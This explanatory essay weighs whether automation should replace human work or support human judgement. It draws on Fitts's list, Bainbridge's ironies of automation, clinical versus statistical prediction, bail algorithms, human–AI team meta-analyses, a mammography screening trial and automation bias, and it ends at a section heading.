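# Should AI compensate for human limits of speed and reliability, or support human judgement?

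## Two ways to divide work between people and machines

Designers of automated systems must decide which parts of the work to give to machines and which to people. The choice is hard because people are slower than computers, get tired, lose attention and judge similar cases differently. *Compensating design* treats these limits as faults to work around, and gives the machine whatever people do too slowly or unreliably. *Supporting design* leaves the decision with a person and uses the machine to help that person judge well.

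Suppose a hospital screens women for breast cancer, and its radiologists read thousands of mammograms a year, nearly all of them normal. The hospital buys software that marks suspicious areas on a scan and estimates the chance of cancer. In a compensating design, the software would read every scan. Patients whose estimated chance of cancer was very low would get an all-clear letter without a radiologist looking at their scans, and the radiologists would read the rest. In a supporting design, a radiologist would still read every scan, use the software's marks as a second look, and decide whom to call back for tests.

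Both designs could use the same software, but the radiologist's job would be quite different. Under the compensating design, she never sees the routine normal scans, so she cannot catch a cancer that the software scored as low risk. She still reads when she is tired under the supporting design, and she may fall into automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

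### Fitts's list and the three rules

Engineers were debating how to divide work between people and machines long before AI software existed. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists drew up the best-known statement of the problem for the board planning the future of American air traffic control. They used eleven comparisons between people and machines to answer which functions should go to each.

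They thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Some of these claims rested on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see and timed how long they took to begin levelling the aircraft. Pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds with only instruments and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground.

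Fitts and his colleagues compared people with the machines of 1951 and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. Sixty years later, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) pointed out that computers could already beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces. AI models now find patterns, reason from examples and improvise, which covers much of what the list assigned to people. A designer who relies on the list alone will therefore hand over more work each time machines improve, and may eventually leave none for people.

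The list applies one of three rules for dividing tasks that the psychologist Erik Hollnagel distinguishes in a chapter of Sandom and Harvey (2004), *Human Factors for Engineers*. The crudest is the left-over principle: engineers automate whatever they can, usually for efficiency, and people get the rest. Hollnagel grants that this makes sense, but only if the automation always works and never suddenly needs a person. Few systems meet that condition, because the designer would have to foresee every circumstance. *Function Allocation* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory for a conference on nuclear plant control, recommends asking, before dividing any tasks, whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, the designer has to divide the work.

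Fitts's list follows the compensatory principle. The designer compares people and machines on each relevant ability and gives each function to whichever does it better. This works only if the designer can describe the situation in advance and the abilities of both stay more or less constant.

Researchers developed the complementarity principle during the 1990s as a way to sustain and strengthen what people can do. Designers who follow it treat the person and the machine as a single system and work out how that system can stay in control when conditions change. They consider how people's routines will shift as they get used to the equipment, and they let functions overlap so that the person or the machine can take one over when needed.

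Compensating design covers the left-over and compensatory principles. Supporting design is closest to the complementarity principle, but the match is inexact. A system could follow that principle and still let the machine decide at busy moments, and anyone applying Fitts's list literally in 1951 would have left judgement to people.

### Objections to comparing people with machines

Comparing people and machines function by function assumes that one can replace the other without side effects. Specialists call this assumption the substitution myth, and Hollnagel's chapter in Sandom and Harvey illustrates it with anti-lock brakes. Drivers who notice that their brakes have improved feel safer and drive faster or closer to the car in front, which can offset the expected reduction in collisions. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued more generally in 2002 that giving a computer the task it is good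 at creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Nehemiah Jordan had complained in 1963 that once people become comparable to machines, machines can replace them. De Winter and Dodou record that Fitts himself, in 1962, called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that engineers automate what machines do better. They also complain, fairly, that theories of complementarity don't say explicitly whether to automate a given function. But they defend the list as a scientific theory that explains decisions engineers have already made. The critics attack it mainly as a guide to what engineers should do, and it can be a poor guide even if it describes what they do.

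### Levels of automation

Dividing the tasks does not settle how much control a person has while the system runs. A person is *in the loop* if she approves each decision, *on the loop* if she monitors the system and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if she takes no part while it runs. *Human oversight* is broader and covers any arrangement in which people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. An audit of last month's decisions counts as oversight even if nobody was in the loop when the system made them.

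Researchers have drawn finer scales. One by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed five in 1995, which a report by MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises. Applied to the mammograms, they would look like this:

| Level | Software | Radiologist | Position of the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does nothing | Decides and acts | No automation |
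| Decision support | Suggests a reading | Decides and acts | In the loop |
| Consensual AI | Decides, and acts once she agrees | Agrees or refuses | In the loop |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can only veto | On the loop |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Does nothing | Out of the loop |

Hollnagel, in Sandom and Harvey, recommends that operators give consent before the machine acts. He argues that if the machine acts first, operators lose track of what is going on and are poorly prepared to take over.

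A system can automate one stage of a task heavily and another hardly at all, which a single scale can't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The designer sets a level of automation for each. In the supporting version of the mammogram example, the software does some of the analysis and the radiologist makes all the decisions. In the compensating version, the software also makes decisions, at least for the scans it clears. The paper stresses that automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. A designer therefore has to consider how each setting affects a person's workload, skill and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely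 to happen next).

It is uncertain how far such models hold outside the laboratory. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the operator in an industrial plant that mostly runs itself. She criticized a common plan in which the designer considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible, but keeps the operator on to watch the system and take over if it fails.

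Designers make errors too, and their errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running, though Bainbridge concedes that figures on this are hard to interpret and that the people who collect them are reluctant to publish. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection, and may get little help with them.

Taking over from a machine is hard. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output smoothly and with few actions, but this skill fades without use, so a once-skilled operator who has since been watching screens may now handle the plant like a beginner. Losing an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task is called deskilling. The operator will also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes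 before their shift to get this feel. And a takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Watching is no easier, since experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A worse difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant uses a computer precisely to make them better and faster than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer thought inadequate, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which seldom need an operator to step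 in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The ironies count against a halfway arrangement, in which the machine does the job and a person stands by. The designer can avoid this by giving the person more of the work or by making the person unnecessary, so the ironies alone don't make the case for supporting design. Bainbridge took both options seriously. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also recognised that a computer's help can make performance worse, citing a study by Ephrath in which this happened because the operator made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer.

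Fitts and his colleagues had already made many of these points. They doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment and take over when it broke down, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. They wanted controllers to have active, interesting work. They proposed reversing the usual arrangement and having machines monitor people. The controller would direct the traffic, and the equipment would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. This proposal belongs partly to each approach, since a person decides and a machine compensates for the person's lapses.

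### Human variability as a fault and as an asset

The proposal was based on a low estimate of human reliability. Fitts granted that machines are fallible, but held that engineers can generally make them perform specific functions with fewer errors than people. On this view, safety in air traffic control should not depend mainly on people staying alert.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think that this comparison misdirected the whole field. Designers work from an idea of how people will do a job, but the idea never quite matches the job because conditions keep changing and nobody can imagine all of them. People make up for the mismatch by adjusting what they do. Engineers have tried to remove this variability through training, procedures and automation, but Hollnagel and Dekker consider it indispensable because few of the engineers' own solutions would work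 without it.

Their best example comes from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to devise an elaborate routine to carry out before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again every time. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no chance to adapt in this way before its two fatal crashes, because nobody had told them that the aircraft contained software that could force it into a dive.

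Hollnagel and Dekker are not quite fair to Fitts. They attribute to him a remark that industry has been busy perfecting machines and has hardly tried to improve the worker. The remark comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook by Charles Dupin, which Morris Viteles quotes in the foreword to Fitts's report. Dupin goes on to rank the worker above all other instruments because he can observe and correct himself. Viteles then describes a growing acceptance of the principle that "machines should be made for men".

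Hollnagel and Dekker also use "variability" for two different things. The anaesthetic teams varied their work because circumstances required it. A radiologist who reads the same scan differently at the end of a long day also varies, but nothing about the scan requires it, and her inconsistency doesn't make up for a gap in the design. A designer would want to keep the teams' adjustments and eliminate the radiologist's inconsistency. Hollnagel and Dekker come close to conceding this when they write of keeping variability within acceptable limits. Fitts's argument is stronger where cases are alike and the rules are settled, and theirs is stronger where the designer failed to foresee the case. A designer often cannot tell in advance which kind of case will arise.

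### Better results and the right to decide

Most of this argument is about whether giving more of the work to the machine or to the person leads to fewer errors, faster work or a better response to surprises. Experiments and accident records can show which works better for a given task and machine, though the answer may change when the machine improves. Whether a person should decide even when the results are worse is a separate question that measuring accuracy cannot settle. Bainbridge touches on it when she predicts that people will stay involved in automated systems for reasons other than efficiency, one being that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Hollnagel, in Sandom and Harvey, also comes close to it when he separates the question of what people and machines should each do from the question of which is in charge.

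In practice people shift from one question to the other. Suppose trials showed that the mammogram software, working alone, missed fewer cancers than the software and a radiologist together, with no more false alarms. That result would defeat the argument for keeping the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, at least for that software and those patients, but not the argument that a hospital owes its patients a decision from a person who can answer for it. The second argument is close to a demand for meaningful human control, which is control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. But meeting that demand would now mean missing more cancers, and whoever makes it has to say how many more would be too many.

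If the trials had the opposite result, the hospital could keep the radiologist without taking a view on who ought to decide. It would then have to repeat the trials with the next version of the software.

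## When adding a person makes decisions more accurate

People and machines are easiest to compare when both answer the same question from the same facts and the correct answer later becomes known. Psychologists have made such comparisons for about a century, at first using formulas simple enough to calculate by hand. Their results are the best evidence for designing AI to compensate for human limits.

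### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Recht (2025) reconstructs his argument in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released: a clinician weighs the facts in her head, or a statistical rule bases the prediction on how often the outcome occurred among earlier people with the same facts. He considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, and he required that the clinician and the rule get the same information. Under those conditions, he concluded, the rule would never do worse than the clinician.

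The earliest study he found came from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board, and gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors that applied to him, such as having held a job. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, one psychiatrist was right about 85% of the time and the other about 80%, compared with about 86% for Burgess's count. When they predicted a violation, the psychiatrists were right about 30% and 51% of the time, and the count about 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the count produced a prediction for every man.

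Later reviews found much the same. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with experts on 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, formulas did better in 52% and experts in 10%. Even when the two are about equally accurate, the result helps the case for compensating design, because a formula is cheaper and faster than an expert.

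Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score forecasts. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives every prisoner a 30% chance scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is the best possible score when every prisoner gets the same forecast. Now suppose an expert gives half the prisoners 10% and the other half 50%, based on impressions unrelated to who reoffends. Her average forecast is still 30%, but her score worsens to 0.25. Her inconsistency makes her less accurate even though she isn't biased in either direction.

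The same reasoning works for other ways of scoring forecasts. If people with the same data must get the same forecast, and the score is averaged over everyone, the best forecast for each group of people with the same data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group.

This shows that the best possible use of a fixed set of data is statistical, but any particular formula may still have the rates wrong. Formulas are based on past data, and populations change. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The expert may also have noticed a fact that nobody entered in the file.

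Meehl accepted that last point and gave the standard example. A table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the table. But Meehl replied that experts also overrule tables when there is no broken leg. He therefore argued that somebody should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right, and ignore the experts whose exceptions do worse than the table.

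Recht thinks this puts too much weight on the average, because a patient or defendant cares about her own case, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that nobody scored. That is a reason to want more from a decision than accuracy, but Meehl's count is still a valid way to measure accuracy.

### Judges against a bail algorithm

Bail decisions are a modern version of the contest, with much more at stake. An American judge must decide whether to jail a defendant or release him until trial, based on a prediction of what he would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction and simulated letting its rankings decide who went to jail. In the simulation, either crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in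 crime.

Such a simulation is difficult because court records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some people because of something they saw in the courtroom. Those people would then be riskier than released defendants with the same file, and the algorithm would look better than it was.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on how courts assign cases to judges, which is more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the people whom lenient judges release are evidence of how the extra people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The method provides less evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. That gap matters less for a policy that releases more people, because such a policy would mostly start with the less risky defendants.

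Another objection is that the algorithm may not predict everything a judge cares about, which can include violence and racial inequality as well as the overall crime rate. In the simulations, though, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. A harder problem is that court records contain arrests, which are only a stand-in for crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same behaviour. Adding addresses to the data could then improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. For this kind of reason, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the widely shared view that an algorithm should use all the available data. Even a large test set could not reveal the problem if it also recorded only arrests, but a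 person who knows how the police operate could in principle correct for it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used something close to Meehl's count to test whether judges do correct an algorithm's mistakes. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm as if it had released the same share of defendants, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient. They measured pretrial misconduct, meaning that the defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested for a new crime.

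On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants with similar files. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Some of the information that the algorithm lacked was therefore useful, but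 most of the judges in this city could not reliably tell it from noise.

### The condition for review to help

A little arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy. The *harmful override rate*, *o*, is the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and the *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of its wrong answers that she puts right. The team is right when the machine is right and she leaves the answer alone, or when the machine is wrong and she corrects it:

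team accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This exceeds *a* only if the errors she removes, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the errors she adds, *ao*. Rearranged, the condition is

*c*/*o* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer with a harmful override rate of 5% turns 45 right answers into wrong ones. If she also corrects 40% of the machine's 100 wrong answers, the team's accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the machine's 90%. If she corrects 60%, the team reaches 91.5%. She breaks even at 45%, which is nine times her harmful override rate.

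The condition becomes much stricter as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil.

| Machine accuracy | *c*/*o* must exceed | Harmful override rate at which even a reviewer who corrects every error adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

If the machine is right 99% of the time, the reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers would lower accuracy to about 95%, even if she caught every error. A hospital that bought better software could therefore find that its radiologists' review, which used to improve accuracy, now reduced it, even though the same radiologists were working in the same way.

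The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the 40 answers that the reviewer corrected were missed cancers and the 45 that she spoiled were healthy women called back for an unnecessary test. Accuracy went down, but most hospitals would want her to stay. They should weight each kind of error by the harm it does and check whether she prevents more harm than she adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes a similar point about radiology and bail, where a person might be worth including for her effect on rare but very harmful errors. This is a good reason to include her if there is evidence that she catches those errors in particular.

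### Independent errors and knowing when to doubt

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if she doesn't make it too. Suppose a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of the questions and be right on about 97% of those, so disagreement is a useful warning that the machine's answer may be wrong.

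The warning doesn't show who is right. Of every 100 cases, they disagree on 26, and the machine is right in 18 of those and the person in the other 8. If she always insisted on her own answer, her correction rate would be 80% and her harmful override rate 20%. That ratio is four, but it must exceed nine for the team to be more accurate than the machine, and the team would be no more accurate than she is alone. If she always gave way, the team would be only as accurate as the machine. To improve on the machine, she has to recognise when to overrule it. If she does so in half the disagreements where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong, the team's accuracy rises from the machine's 90% to 92.2%, even though she is less accurate than the machine.

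If she instead makes all of the machine's mistakes and some of her own, her correction rate is zero and every override does harm. Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may make the same mistakes when they draw on the same publications and data, or accept the same conventional assumptions. Errors can also become correlated during the review, if the reviewer sees the machine's wrong answer first and is swayed by it.

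Some evidence from medicine suggests that human and AI errors can differ enough to make combining their judgements useful. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses made by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases found that groups containing both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to systematically different errors that cancel out. However, pooling several diagnoses differs from asking one doctor to approve a machine's answer, because that doctor has to decide alone when to doubt it.

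### What experiments on teams found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that measured how well people and AI performed, each alone and both together. They started with 5,126 papers and ended with 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 results. Because the experiments used different measures, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

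They found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They call an improvement over people alone *human augmentation* and an improvement over both *human–AI synergy*, so on average they found augmentation but no synergy. Much confusion about whether people and AI work well together comes from mixing these up. Augmentation is the relevant measure for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal or ethical reasons, while synergy is relevant if the hospital is free to let the software decide.

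The average combines results that differed by whether people or the AI performed better alone, and by type of task. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Tasks that involved choosing among set options showed an average loss of 0.27, while creating something, such as text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19. There were only 34 results for creative tasks and their average gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

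Two tasks from one study show how the split can arise. Both used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the formula gives the same threshold for each. To improve on the AI's accuracy, people had to correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. They must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to get from 73% to 90% on the bird task, and spoiled at least 5% of its right answers on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. These numbers fit that explanation, but it is still a hypothesis.

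Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and offers a possible reason. Most of the studies overlooked features that would help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that gave this feedback and negative synergy in studies that did not. The evidence is tentative, but it makes sense that people need to see a machine's mistakes to learn where it fails. A radiologist has little chance to do this if nobody tells her which of the scans she cleared later turned out to show cancer.

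*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, this time by 0.35. These results do not support the idea that the losses are fading, though there was some reason to think they might be. The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

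AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors in the details. A more serious limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so an employer cannot tell from most of the experiments whether adding a person helps.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. The paper calls this synergy, but in the terms used above it is augmentation, because the comparison is with people working alone. The result therefore does not contradict the earlier findings. More relevant to synergy, people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Skill at working with AI was only moderately correlated with skill at working alone,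 so an employer choosing reviewers should test how well they work with AI.

### Dividing the work instead of reviewing it

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI produced. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. Vaccaro and colleagues had more data in 2026 and found that augmentation and synergy were both greater where people and AI divided the labour. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

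Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruitment at the Danish agency Jobindex, although they measured gender balance and not accuracy. Their data covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 candidates from the agency's database. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip them and search straight away.

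Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a result of 1 means parity. They compared the people recruiters contacted with the people at the top of the algorithm's list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

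When recruiters used both the algorithm's list and their own searches, the candidates they picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.88 for those they found afterwards themselves. Reviewing the list improved the ratio, but the recruiters' own searches improved it more. A recruiter who could only approve or reject recommendations could not have added the women the algorithm left out.

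Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations improved recruiters' later searches. That is possible, but recruiters chose when to look at them, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The algorithm's own lists were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked (0.71), so part of the difference may come from the vacancies. The measure is also limited as a test of fairness because it compares women and men across all the available CVs, not just those qualified for each job. The agency doesn't know who was eventually hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists contained better candidates.

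Another way to divide the work is to have the machine decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person, which computer scientists call *deferral*. Suppose the machine that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases also gives a confidence score for each answer. In the 800 cases with the highest scores, it gets 768 right, or 96%. In the remaining 200, it gets only 132 right, or 66%. A person who would get 160 of those 200 right raises the total to 928. Her 80% accuracy on those cases is below the machine's overall 90%, but she improves the total because the machine gets only 66% of the same cases right. She also can't change any of the machine's 768 right answers to wrong ones, because she never sees those cases.

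She never sees the 32 cases the machine decides wrongly, either. Sorting works only if the machine is seldom both sure and wrong, and if the cases that are hard for the machine are easier for the person. If she got 120 of her 200 right, the total correct would drop to 888, and the machine would have done better alone. A court with good records of its judges' overrides could likewise send the doubtful cases to the few judges who beat the algorithm.

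The MASAI trial in Sweden tested sorting in breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below and two read those that scored 10, which cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The share of women who had a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it.

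Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. The results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results established that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin the trial had set. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%.

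MASAI is good evidence that software can take over much of the second radiologist's work. It provides much less evidence about replacing the first, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial therefore did not test sending low-risk women an all-clear letter without a radiologist reading their scans. The software also both sorted the scans and marked them, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. To find out whether the remaining radiologist makes screening more accurate, a trial would have to measure which errors she corrects and which she introduces on scans that the software classifies as safe.

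## Automation bias and deference to AI advice

Because of automation bias, a reviewer who sees a machine's answer before forming her own may adopt its mistakes. If she does, her agreement is no evidence that the answer is correct.

The standard demonstration of automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task that included monitoring a set of instruments. Some students also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The students without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it made *errors of omission*, missing events that the aid had failed to flag, and *errors of commission*, doing what the aid recommended when it was wrong. The errors of commission are more surprising, because other instruments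 in plain view contradicted the aid, and the students knew from their training that those instruments were always right.

### How advice replaces checking

In the usual explanation, the advice often arrives before the person has looked at the evidence and acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in 1974 with numerical estimates. On this account, a person who already has an answer in mind notices evidence that fits it and stops looking sooner. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of mental engagement, which makes people more likely to adopt a recommendation than to question it.

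Suppose the mammogram software marks a harmless shadow in a woman's left breast and misses a small tumour in the right. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she examines the shadow closely, finds it a little irregular, and calls the woman back. If she also misses the tumour because she only glances at the unmarked right breast, that is an error of omission. The error of omission is harder to catch afterwards because the software produced nothing for anyone to question.

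Following a machine's wrong advice is not always a bias. If the software is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 85%, she will do better if she usually defers to it, but she will then share most of its mistakes. Deferring also saves her effort, which is one reason the hospital bought the software. To show that the advice harmed her judgement, a researcher needs evidence that she would have got the case right without it, or that she had good evidence against it and didn't use it. Skitka and her colleagues could show this because their experiment included a group without the aid and the other instruments were always right. Some later experiments show it less clearly.

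### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists time to start trusting the system.

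The last column of this table applies the condition under which review helps, *c*/*o* > *a*/(1 − *a*). Choosing a wrong category after a right suggestion counts as a harmful override, and choosing the right category after a wrong suggestion counts as a correction.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Review helps only if the machine's accuracy is below |
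|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read scans correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of those scans.

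The thresholds are harsh partly because a radiologist who was one category out on the scale counted as wrong, even if the patient would have received much the same care. The figures also compare accuracy after right and wrong advice, but not without advice, so they do not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. A fall from about 80% to about 20% is too large for difficult scans alone to explain, but the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

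The results from the five very experienced radiologists suggest that expertise helps protect people from automation bias, but it may not always do so. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. A plausible reason is that they dismissed cancers they would have found unaided because the software had not marked them. Six readers is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most skilled people lose nothing by accepting help.

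Training people about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy, and an eye-tracking study in which readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer, an example of omission.

The same review gives good reasons not to reject advice altogether. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths and in 40.4% when it was not used. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of benefit in such detection tasks is stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes mostly from single studies or weaker designs. Those studies show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but a hospital also needs to know how often its system gives wrong advice. If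 errors are rare, patients may be better off with the system even though their doctors are biased towards its advice.

### Doctors with a failing AI

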